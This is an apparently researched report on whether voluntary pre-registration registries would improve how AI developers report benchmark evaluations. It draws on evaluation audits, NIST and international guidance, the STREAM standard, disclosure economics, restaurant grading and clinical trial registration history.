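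The missing settings matter most when scores disagree. The audit found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether one tester made a mistake, used a better prompt or tested a slightly different model. Outside checks were also less common on agent benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 15.1% of results, than on safety benchmarks, where they were the only source for 0.8%.

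The audit also checked how well the 635 benchmarks were documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its 28 fields filled in. All of them included scores, but none had a link to a pre-registration.

The zero means that no published record for these benchmarks links to a plan. It doesn't show that 635 testers refused to register one. Much of the corpus comes from leaderboards, papers and software logs, and many of the original testers may never have seen a form with a space for the link. Evaluation Cards also leaves planning decisions to separate pre-registration systems, so a plan on the Open Science Framework would have counted as missing if nobody had added the link.

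By 11 November 2026, the live Evaluation Cards site covered 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lacked at least one applicable setting. The June figure was 96.5%, but the two are not directly comparable because the site now checks a different list of settings, which includes the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software and the number of attempts. The closest match between the two lists is the limit on answer length, which was missing from 95.6% in June and 77% in November.

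The corpus has also more than doubled, which could explain the improvement without any change in developers' habits. If the June records stayed as they were and the new list made no difference, the November figure would result if about a third of the roughly 84,000 new combinations were complete. A few large uploads from software that logs its settings could supply that many. Outside testers account for 92% of the combinations on the site and developers for 8%, so the overall figure is very little help in judging whether developers have moved from zero.

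### Where a developer could file a plan

PRML is the format used by falsify, the tool that hashes a test's metric and threshold before the run. It has a public registry and adapters for several testing frameworks, including Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its funding page on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, it had no outside funding and no paid pilot in late August 2026.

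PRML's developer will put the project into maintenance mode unless one of three signs of demand appears by 1 February 2027: an organisation requires a PRML receipt before it accepts an evaluation, a customer pays for work that uses PRML, or a testing framework builds it in as an option. If an organisation did require receipts, registration would no longer be voluntary for testers who submit evaluations to it.

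The test has changed once. The page originally gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a testing framework. The developer posted a dated correction explaining that the new deadline reflected the timing of funding decisions. Readers can judge whether that is a good reason, as a registry is supposed to let them do when a plan changes.

One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. If that is common, outside testers may find a registry less useful than its supporters expect, although the public still can't check plans that firms don't publish.

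Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme, asks participants in writing to publish their thresholds for passing. PRML's developer reviewed the 29 case studies published from the programme's 2025 and 2026 rounds and found that only three let a reader work out the rule for passing, and only one stated a numerical threshold. This compliance rate of about 10% suggests that a voluntary request may not be enough. But the developer has a product to promote, and the programme didn't ask participants to prove that they had set their thresholds in advance.

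The Open Science Framework is better established, and some academics already use it for studies of AI evaluation. *Frontier Lag*, for example, states in its methods section that its plan was time-stamped before the preprint was released. Such a time stamp is a much weaker guarantee than one from before data collection.

A short search found no registries that AI developers had launched or adopted since summer 2026, though it could have missed a small one. The nearest new scheme was *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary testing programme started in July 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency. It tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hiding the data makes it much harder for developers to try ten settings beforehand and enter the best. Developers can still decline to take part, and the programme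 does not list the other tests they have run.

### Guidance that recommends plans without requiring them

NIST has also drafted general, voluntary guidance on benchmarks. It released the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The intended readers include technical staff at AI developers. According to PRML's Manifund page, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration.

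In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice*. Its glossary calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before setting up the model for testing. Writing a draft report that early is demanding, but the whole process could take place inside the evaluator's organisation because the definition doesn't mention a registry or public filing.

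The network's main safeguard against picking the best of ten settings is to split the questions into two sets. As a starting point, the network suggests that evaluators tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the 20–30% they set aside. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded.

This removes the upward bias but makes the score less precise. If a developer set aside a quarter of the 500 questions in the earlier example and reported a score on those 125, the standard error would double from about 2 percentage points to about 4. A small lead over a rival would then be even weaker evidence that the model is better. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

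The document's main audience is third-party evaluators, not developers. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and uplift studies, which provide much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. A companion post from ISED covers developers too. It sets out the minimum that any evaluator should disclose (the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest), but doesn't include an advance plan.

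*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about what developers should put in a model report. Researchers from Stanford and several AI safety and biosecurity organisations wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies. One of its 28 criteria covers what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion on risk, and full credit for it requires reporting on pre-registration.

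The only reward for following STREAM is full credit, and a developer can ignore the standard without penalty. STREAM also assesses only how well a report describes a test, so a developer could earn high marks for a thorough account of a weak benchmark.

### How three model reports scored against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports. They sent their draft assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing the scores.

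The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, counting each criterion separately, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

One of the seven criteria covered what would have changed the conclusion. None of the reports reached the minimum for partial credit, so pre-registration did not affect their scores.

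Two of the companies had some of what a registered plan requires. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results to judge whether risk was higher or lower. OpenAI used what it called "indicative thresholds" internally. To register a plan, both companies would have needed to publish or file such criteria before testing and explain how they would interpret mixed results.

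The comparison also showed a problem that a registered plan would not have solved. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later tried both models in a harder format that required every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the o3 report appeared, so OpenAI could have registered the easier one in good faith and still missed the improvement.

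Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the researchers added published human scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The human virology score came from the harder format, so the comparison on that test favors the model. Readers of the original report would still have had little idea how close the model was to expert performance.

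All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and cannot show whether the standard has had any effect. Three reports on one kind of risk are also limited evidence about the industry, and by December 2026 they were about eighteen months old. The researchers had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Scoring newer reports from the same companies would test that, although higher scores might reflect many pressures besides STREAM.

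### What uptake can reveal about reporting

If developers rarely file plans, filing can't have changed their reporting much. The evidence is too thin to estimate how often developers use registries, but it gives no sign that they will use one just because it is available. It's early to judge the AI schemes, since Every Eval Ever was ten months old in December 2026 and PRML was younger. Low uptake also leaves too few cases to show how registering would affect a developer.

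A results registry could affect developers that never submit anything to it. A company might start stating the sampling temperature in its model reports if it expects Evaluation Cards to show that field as blank beside its score. Counting submissions would miss this effect, so researchers would have to compare the same fields in developers' own reports from before and after the site opened.

Every Eval Ever's permanent records and its labels for first-party and third-party results would help with such a comparison. The researchers would need to keep the list of fields fixed, which the live site does not do, and sort results by the date the developer published them rather than the date a volunteer uploaded them. They would also need to account for any new guidance or laws from the same months.

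Even a clear improvement in those fields would reveal little about selective reporting. The developer that ran thirty benchmarks could file only its twelve published results, with every setting filled in. Its record on Evaluation Cards would go from almost empty to complete without mentioning the other eighteen benchmarks.

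## Why a developer would or would not register by choice

Developers have filed very little so far, but according to one economic argument, they don't need to be forced to file. If readers assume that every missing result is bad, a developer gains nothing by hiding any but its very worst results, so it discloses nearly all of them. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of a product.

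### How silence unravels

Suppose many developers have run the same benchmark, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Readers value a model at its published score. If it has none, they value it at the average score of all the developers that haven't published. Before anyone publishes, that average is 50, so every developer scoring above 50 does better by publishing. The average for the rest is then 25, so everyone above 25 publishes. The average keeps halving, and after seven rounds only developers with scores below 1 haven't published. A voluntary registry would then contain almost the same results as a compulsory one.

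Costs stop disclosure before it reaches every developer. Jin explains in *Competition and disclosure incentives* that firms above some threshold of quality then disclose and the rest stay silent. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, the threshold is 20. A developer that scores 20 is left with 10 after the cost of publishing, the same as it would get by staying silent and being judged at the average of everyone below 20. At a cost of 30 the threshold rises to 60, and at 50 or more nobody publishes.

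Readers may not know how large the cost of disclosure is. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this uncertainty can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. Its model allows for firms that privately benefit from disclosure. For example, an AI developer might publish a poor safety result to warn its users or keep a regulator's trust.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may simply have nothing to disclose. Suppose publishing is free, but a quarter of developers never ran the benchmark and can't prove that they didn't. Developers that ran it and scored below 33 will then stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no score and would average 50 if they ran the benchmark, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent model at 33, and a developer that scored 20 is better off staying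 silent.

Dye's point fits AI closely, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer skipped a benchmark or ran it and hid the score. A registered plan would show that the developer had meant to run the test. This makes registration useful to readers, but it also gives a developer that expects a bad score a good reason not to register.

### How well AI evaluations fit the theory

Unravelling requires results that outsiders can check and that developers can publish with little effort. Both conditions roughly hold for a public benchmark run on a released model, because the developer already has the score and anyone with the settings and some money can rerun the test. Outsiders can't easily repeat a red-teaming exercise or a trial with human participants, and they can't repeat any test on a model version that the developer never released.

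Readers must also know what a developer could have disclosed. They can notice when a launch page omits a benchmark that every rival reports, but not when it omits an internal test they have never heard of. In their documentation, Reuel and colleagues ask whether a public, time-stamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation, and whether it gave criteria for including or excluding tasks. A good answer would help readers judge the benchmark, but they still wouldn't know which other benchmarks the developer had run.

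*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden quality affects AI markets, is pessimistic for similar reasons. It argues that developers can choose what to include in their model cards and which benchmark scores to report, and that silence is profitable unless rules are enforceable and also work on real readers. The effect on real readers matters because the theory assumes that readers are very suspicious.

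### Whether readers distrust silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs to see whether senders stayed silent by mistake or because they expected silence to benefit them.

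Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

Moderate credulity among readers is enough to stop the unravelling. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose half the readers value any model with an unpublished score at 50, and the other half correctly work out the average score of those models. If publishing is free and every model has been tested, developers whose models score below 33 would still do best by not publishing.

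Readers of model reports rarely get feedback that might make them more suspicious. Someone who chooses a model from its launch page may be disappointed, but will seldom learn that the developer left out a relevant score. Large customers and professional evaluators probably do better, since they can run their own tests and compare the results with what the developer published. A laboratory game can't show what share of a developer's audience these readers make up.

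### Salad dressing and health plans

Markets with voluntary disclosure show partial unravelling. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and the fattest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry a label.

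The new labels put shoppers off, so shoppers had apparently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Dressing was a fairly easy case for the theory, because fat content is a single number that a laboratory can check, and shoppers know that every dressing has one. Buyers of AI models know much less about what has been left unreported.

Jin studied a more complicated product, the health maintenance organisation (HMO), a kind of American health plan. From 1991, plans could apply for accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an independent non-profit body. Applying cost $10,000, and preparing cost an estimated $20,000 to $90,000 more. The NCQA published the outcome even when it refused accreditation. By the end of 1998, 36% of plans had applied. They covered 69% of HMO patients, so larger plans were more likely to apply.

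The NCQA also published quality statistics and patient satisfaction scores, and health plans could take part without paying a fee. About 30% took part each year between 1996 and 1998. Plans still had to collect the data, but the low uptake suggests that waiving the fee for an AI registry would not be enough to get most developers to register.

Jin also found that, after allowing for differences in cost and demand, plans with more competitors were less likely to disclose. The earliest disclosures came in the most competitive areas, but by the end of 1998 areas with more plans had a smaller share disclosing. Jin's explanation is that plans used disclosure to stand out from their rivals, so a plan had less reason to disclose once others had done so. If AI developers behave similarly, one or two might register and advertise it, while the others compete on price or features.

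Some firms also had reasons to hide good results. Jung (2010) argues in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* that health plans withheld information when they expected it to attract high-risk members, who cost more to insure. A developer could face a similar problem with a test of chemistry knowledge, where a high score might impress customers but also draw the attention of regulators and people with bad intentions.

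An organization that discloses its results one year may not do so the next. PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes a study of whether health plans' quality scores in 1997 and 1998 predicted which plans would stop reporting publicly a year later. Danny McCormick, one of the researchers, accused many plans of "manipulating the system" and making HMO quality look better than it was. An AI registry would have the same weakness if developers could file results for a strong model and then file nothing for a weaker one.

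### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most encouraging evidence for voluntary disclosure comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant a hygiene grade card after its next inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and others left the choice to the owner, at least for some months. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared mandatory and voluntary display using inspection scores and revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and hospital records from across California.

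| Estimated effect of grade cards | Compulsory display | Voluntary display | Voluntary effect as a share of compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score (out of 100) | +4.40 points | +3.25 points | 74% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% | 58% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% | 65% |

Voluntary display therefore had roughly 60% to 75% of the effect of compulsory display. That is a good result for a policy that let owners hide a bad grade, but Jin and Leslie warn against treating it as strong evidence for unravelling. Owners in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon and cleaned up in advance. By the end of 1998, cities containing about 80% of the restaurants had made display compulsory.

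The revenue figures also suggest that diners didn't interpret a missing grade card as the theory predicts. Under voluntary display, restaurants with a B or C earned about as much extra revenue as those with an A, within the precision of the estimates. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so customers who saw no card assumed the inspector had not yet visited. This is the problem Dye described, and it let restaurants with mediocre grades pass as ungraded.

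Under the Los Angeles policy, only the display of grade cards was voluntary. County inspectors visited every restaurant unannounced, scored it by the county's rules and issued an official card. They could also close it for very poor hygiene. Jin and Leslie (2005), in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, say that restaurant workers would probably neglect hygiene if nobody regulated or monitored it. A developer using a voluntary registry chooses, runs and scores its own tests, then decides whether to file the results. To match the Los Angeles policy, an outside body would have to test every model on a fixed set of benchmarks, and developers could choose only whether to show the scores on their launch pages.

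Even compulsory inspection didn't make the grades fully reliable. Once grade cards began, scores bunched sharply at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked violations to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. The fall in hospital admissions is therefore better evidence of cleaner kitchens than the rise in scores.

### Restaurants that declined an A

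In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced a voluntary scheme that resembles pre-registration more closely. Before each routine inspection, the manager had to decide whether to receive a letter grade and have it posted on the county's website. If the manager declined, the website showed "not participating" but still listed the detailed inspection results, from which a determined reader could work out the grade.

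The restaurant grading scheme nearly met the theory's conditions, since disclosure was free, an official had checked the result, and everyone could see who had declined. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that managers accepted a grade in only 58% of about 65,000 inspections. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A.

As expected, restaurants that earned an A were more likely to have accepted a grade than those that earned a B, and those with a B were more likely than those with a C or D. Within the A group, however, the cleaner restaurants were less likely to accept. Bederson and colleagues tested several explanations and favoured countersignalling, in which the best firms don't advertise their quality because, unlike lesser firms, they don't need to. This fits their finding that A restaurants with better customer reviews and better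 past inspections were also less likely to accept a grade.

A leading AI developer might skip a registry because it already has customers and a reputation, while a smaller rival needs a way to show that its scores are honest. If leading developers skipped it, readers would be wrong to assume that unregistered results are the worst ones, and weaker developers would feel less pressure to register.

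A developer may also choose not to register because it fears setting a precedent. A firm that discloses this year may face awkward questions if it stops next year. Bederson and colleagues looked for this effect among the restaurants and didn't find it. But an AI developer releases only a few prominent models a year, and journalists would probably notice if one of them had no entry.

### Registering early or waiting for the result

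A developer deciding whether to file a plan has a harder choice than a seller who knows the quality of its product, because the developer doesn't yet know how the test will turn out. *Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) models this choice for economists running experiments. A researcher starts with some private information about whether a hypothesis is true, such as a hunch from earlier work. They decide whether to run the experiment and whether to register it beforehand. If they don't, they can still register it once they know the result. Outsiders see the result and when the experiment was registered, and the researcher's reward depends on how strongly outsiders then believe the hypothesis.

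Registering early signals confidence, because only a developer who expects a good result is willing to commit in advance. A developer who waits can register after a good result and skip registration after a bad one. In a small example with invented payoffs, registering subtracts 1 from the developer's payoff. A good result is worth 5 if the developer registered early and 4 if it registered late. A bad result subtracts a further 2 if the developer registered early, and nothing if it never registered.

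With a 60% chance of a good result, registering early is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 1.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (4 − 1) = 1.8, so the developer waits. The table also includes a less promising test, with a 40% chance of a good result.

| | 60% chance of a good result | 40% chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of registering early | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Value of waiting | 1.8 | 1.2 |
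| Value of never registering | 0 | 0 |
| Entries per 100 tests, late registration allowed | 60, all good results | 40, all good results |
| Entries per 100 tests, late registration banned | 100, including 40 bad results | 0 |

A ban on late registration works very well for tests with a 60% chance of success, because every developer registers early and the registry records 40 failures that would otherwise have stayed hidden. For tests with a 40% chance, no developer registers at all under the ban. With these payoffs, developers with better than a 75% chance of success register early even without a ban, and those with less than a 43% chance never do. The ban therefore leads only the developers in between to switch to early registration.

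In the real model, rewards depend on outsiders' beliefs, so they change as researchers change their behaviour, unlike the fixed payoffs of 5 and 4. If a ban on late registration pushes less confident researchers into registering early, an early entry becomes weaker evidence of confidence and brings a smaller reward. Abrams and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a ban never reduces the share of experiments registered early or increases the number of experiments that researchers start. A developer that can't register late might therefore decide not to run a doubtful test, which would be a bad outcome if the test were a safety evaluation.

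Banning late registration can raise or lower the total number of registrations. Abrams and colleagues modeled such a ban using 12 sets of numbers that roughly reproduced the even split between early and late entries in the American Economic Association's registry. Early registration rose in all 12. Total registration rose in six, in one case from 17.9% of experiments to 28.9%, and fell in the other six, in one case from 7.9% to 5.7%. The ban worked better when researchers had little idea beforehand how the experiment would turn out. It may therefore work less well for ordinary benchmarks, since a developer can usually guess its score from earlier versions of the model.

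These calculations also include a reward for registering that an AI developer would not get. For any given level of belief, an unregistered study earns only 80% as much as a registered one, because the association's journals require registration for field experiments. Late registration depends entirely on this bonus, since outsiders in the model have already seen the result and a late entry doesn't change what they believe. Without a body that requires registration, the bonus may be close to zero, and a developer that can announce a good score on its own website would have no reason to make even a small effort to register it afterwards.

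Early registration could still benefit a developer if readers notice the commitment and value it. Abrams and colleagues point out that if outsiders can't tell early entries from late ones, every researcher who registers will wait. The economics registry marks the difference with a small clock icon, orange for early and grey for late. The three economists had not noticed the icon before they began the study. An AI registry would need to make the timing much more obvious, ideally by showing it next to the score on any page that repeats the score.

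In the model, outsiders see the result of every experiment. This leaves out one of the main worries about AI reporting, which is that a developer can hide the result as well as the plan. That option makes staying out of the registry more attractive than the model implies.

A developer can also register only the tests it expects to pass. Public bodies have been similarly selective in registering the algorithms they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites research showing that the registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial municipal systems and excluded sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. An evaluation registry could likewise end up with hundreds of entries on grade-school mathematics and none on chemical weapons.

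### Secrets, leaks and hazards

Even a developer that expects good results may not want to publish its plans. From an entry filed two months before a launch, rivals could learn that a new model exists, roughly when it will appear and what the developer thinks it does well. Sealing the plan until launch would hide most of this information. The economics registry already lets researchers hide some fields until a later date, and an AI developer could publish only a hash of its plan until launch day. Rivals would still learn something from the number and timing of sealed entries, but much less than from the plans themselves.

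A developer can register a plan without leaking the test questions, since the plan can name the benchmark and include only a hash of the question file. A benchmark loses its value once models have trained on the answers, but few developers should need to avoid registering for this reason alone.

 

Hazardous details make registration harder. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post about a registry for researchers, warns that leaving out dangerous work could create obvious gaps in the record, which a novice could then fill. Registering an experiment also shouldn't oblige researchers to publish a dangerous result, but withholding the result might itself reveal what they found. The post concludes that such a registry is probably not worthwhile, and favors small grants for writing up negative results.

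The worry about exposing gaps is weaker for developers' own evaluations. The post concedes that the argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear picture of the field. Leading developers already say in their model reports that they test for chemical and biological risks, so a registry entry that names the category gives an attacker little new information.

The worry about withholding results is more serious. If a developer publishes reassuring results and seals alarming ones, readers can infer from any sealed result that the model can do something dangerous. The developer could avoid this by committing in advance to publish only that it had completed the test and lodged the result with a named third party, whatever the result was. The public would learn less from each entry, but could no longer infer that a sealed result was alarming.

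A trusted third party could also hold commercially sensitive plans. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside assessments of AI developers, notes that financial auditors already have a duty of confidentiality and that some AI evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. It also suggests exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings.

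An exit clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would also let the developer leave after seeing a bad score. The third party could reduce this problem by publishing a few numbers and keeping everything else confidential. For the developer with thirty benchmarks, it might report that the developer registered thirty tests, completed all thirty and published twelve. But a developer that wanted to hide the other eighteen would have little reason to agree to this.

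The objection that registration would slow developers down is the easiest to answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes compulsory registration of certain research plans with an authority, and suggests automating it to reduce delay. It contrasts this with the much slower reviews by American ethics boards and drug regulators. A voluntary registry doesn't need to approve anything, so software could file a short plan automatically when a test starts. The developer would still spend time explaining changes, and its lawyers might want to read each entry before it is filed.

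Registering could also save a developer effort on legal reporting, if the registry entry used the same format as the legal report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that evidence from an outside assessment may similarly help a developer meet its reporting duties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A developer that registered to save this effort would be doing so partly because of a law.

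## Clinical trials before and after registration became compulsory

The closest test of a voluntary registry comes from medicine. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and for about five years many sponsors (the companies, universities and agencies responsible for trials) could ignore it without consequence. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. A 2007 US law then required the sponsors of many trials to file their results too, and allowed fines for those who didn't. Filing rose at each stage but remained well below what the rules required. It is much harder to establish whether the results that doctors read were reported more honestly.

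### Which trials the law already covered

Some trials had to be registered at ClinicalTrials.gov from the start. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) explain in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov Between May and October 2005* that a 1997 law required sponsors to register trials that tested whether a treatment worked against a serious or life-threatening condition. The law applied if the sponsor ran the trial under an investigational new drug application, which a company files with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying an unapproved drug on people. A company testing a hay-fever drug did not have to register its trial.

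Many companies that were required to register their trials did not. The FDA checked ClinicalTrials.gov against its own lists and found that only 48% of industry-funded cancer trials appeared there in 2002, according to BioSpace's *FDA: Most Drug Makers Skip Study Listings*. For trials from the National Cancer Institute, a government body, the figure was over 90%. Willingness may not explain the whole gap, because the institute ran its own registry, which passed records on to ClinicalTrials.gov, so its researchers had less extra work to do.

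The voluntary period was very short for some sponsors that the law did not cover. Until October 2004, the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, accepted only trials with US federal funding or an FDA application. By the time a European university could register its own trial there, the journal editors had already announced, a month earlier, that they would soon require registration. The voluntary period was longest for trials that the registry accepted but the law did not cover, such as the trial of the hay-fever drug.

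### The editors' deadline

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had 11 member journals, including the New England Journal of Medicine. They would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient, a rule De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) restated in *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. Sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September to register them. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) notes an exemption for studies of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug.

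Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the library, counted the registry's records before and after these dates. The table covers trials of treatments but not observational studies.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
| Industry | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | About 18 times as many |

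The whole registry, including observational studies, grew by 73%, from 13,153 records to 22,714. Besides the deadline, sponsors faced recent public anger over undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx, and drug industry associations had been encouraging registration since January. But neither of these pressures would explain why most of the increase came in a spike immediately before and after 13 September.

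The eighteenfold rise for universities exaggerates the change in their behaviour, because the registry had only recently opened to many of their trials. Companies' trials under FDA applications are a fairer test, because companies could have registered them at any time from 2000. They had registered 2,010 in five years, and the total then rose by 75%, to 3,516, in less than five months.

Some of the surge was a backlog. Japan's UMIN-CTR registry, which has data from June 2005, received 112 registrations that September and then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Most of the September entries were probably for trials already under way, whose sponsors wanted to keep the option of publishing in a leading journal.

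The journals also had influence beyond the reach of US law. Of the trials that universities, foundations and similar bodies registered before 20 May, 21% took place outside the United States, compared with 52% of those they added by October. AI developers can also be based anywhere, so a refusal like the journals' that matters to developers in several countries could influence some whom one country's law would not reach.

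### Blank boxes and vague outcomes

In the summer of 2005, the registry had a field for a trial's primary outcome, the main result the trial sets out to measure, but sponsors could leave it blank. Specifying the primary outcome does more than any other part of a plan to prevent selective reporting, so sponsors could register a trial without committing themselves to much.

Companies registered 2,670 trials of treatments between the two dates and left the box blank for 24% of them. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials, Novartis for 8 of 239 and Hoffmann–La Roche for none of 13. Novartis accounted for more than a third of the blanks.

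Zarin and colleagues then graded 657 completed boxes from the ten companies with the largest US drug sales. Some contained only "clinical response" or "tolerability", while others were as exact as "mortality from any cause at 30 days". Only 31% gave both a specific measure and the time when researchers would take it. Counting blank boxes, roughly a fifth of the trials these ten companies registered that summer had an outcome precise enough to hold the companies to. An AI registry with an optional box for the prompt or the number of attempts would probably get many blank or vague entries too.

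### Journals that published unregistered trials

It is impossible to tell from the size of a registry how many trials were left out of it. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), whose study Abrams and colleagues summarise, started instead from published papers. They found 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that were indexed in 2008, in the general and specialty journals with the highest impact factors.

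Researchers never registered 89 of these trials (28%). They registered another 48 only after the trial was over, and 39 before it ended but without a clear primary outcome. The remaining 147 (46%) had a clear primary outcome on file before the trial ended. Three years after the deadline, researchers could still publish an unregistered trial in a prominent journal. However, some journals in the sample may not have adopted the policy, and some trials may have finished before it began, so editors did not necessarily ignore a violation in all 89 cases.

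Progress since then has been slow. *Registration of published randomized trials* combines 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimates that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Among trials that began enrolling patients after 2005, the pooled share was 65% (confidence interval 50% to 78%). These percentages are a better guide to how common registration had become than the 73% jump in the registry's size, which makes progress look much greater.

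### A duty to file results

The 2007 Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act went further than the editors by requiring sponsors of many trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published them. A detailed federal rule followed in September 2016, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Results are due within a year of a trial's primary completion. Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day, which would come to $3.65 million for results posted a year late.

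Early compliance was poor. Anderson and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law and had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors reported results within a year for 13.4% of them. Many of the rest were reported late. In a study of cancer drug trials with a duty to report, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) found that slightly more than half had reported results after three years.

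Those trials ended before the detailed rule existed. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker of late trials, describes the law as effectively in force only for trials due after January 2018. Anderson's 13.4% is therefore better evidence about a vague, unenforced duty than about the current law.

The newest figure is from the FDA, which reported in April 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the requirement, and already past their deadline, had no results on the registry. About 70% had filed something. This isn't directly comparable with the 13% found by Anderson and colleagues, who counted results filed on time, whereas the FDA counted results filed at any time. Nguyen's three-year figure is more comparable and suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than a rise from 13% to 70%.

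Compliance has also been poor in publicly funded research. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, cites a 2022 government audit which found that more than half of the trials it examined at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had breached the reporting requirements. The NIH also runs the registry, through its National Library of Medicine.

Punishment has been very rare. A sponsor that misses the deadline may first get a "pre-notice", then a formal notice of noncompliance, and may face a fine if it doesn't correct the violation within 30 days. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. UAEM had petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year (FDA, 2024), which is more than the agency sent in those thirteen years.

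The FDA's public list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, named eight recipients of notices in July 2026 and showed no fines against them. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). The letter to Duchesnay concerns missing results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents, a group for whom doctors presumably have little other evidence.

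The agency has relied on persuasion for everyone else. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In its announcement, the agency said the messages "seek voluntary compliance", although Congress made compliance mandatory in 2007.

### Rules without enforcement

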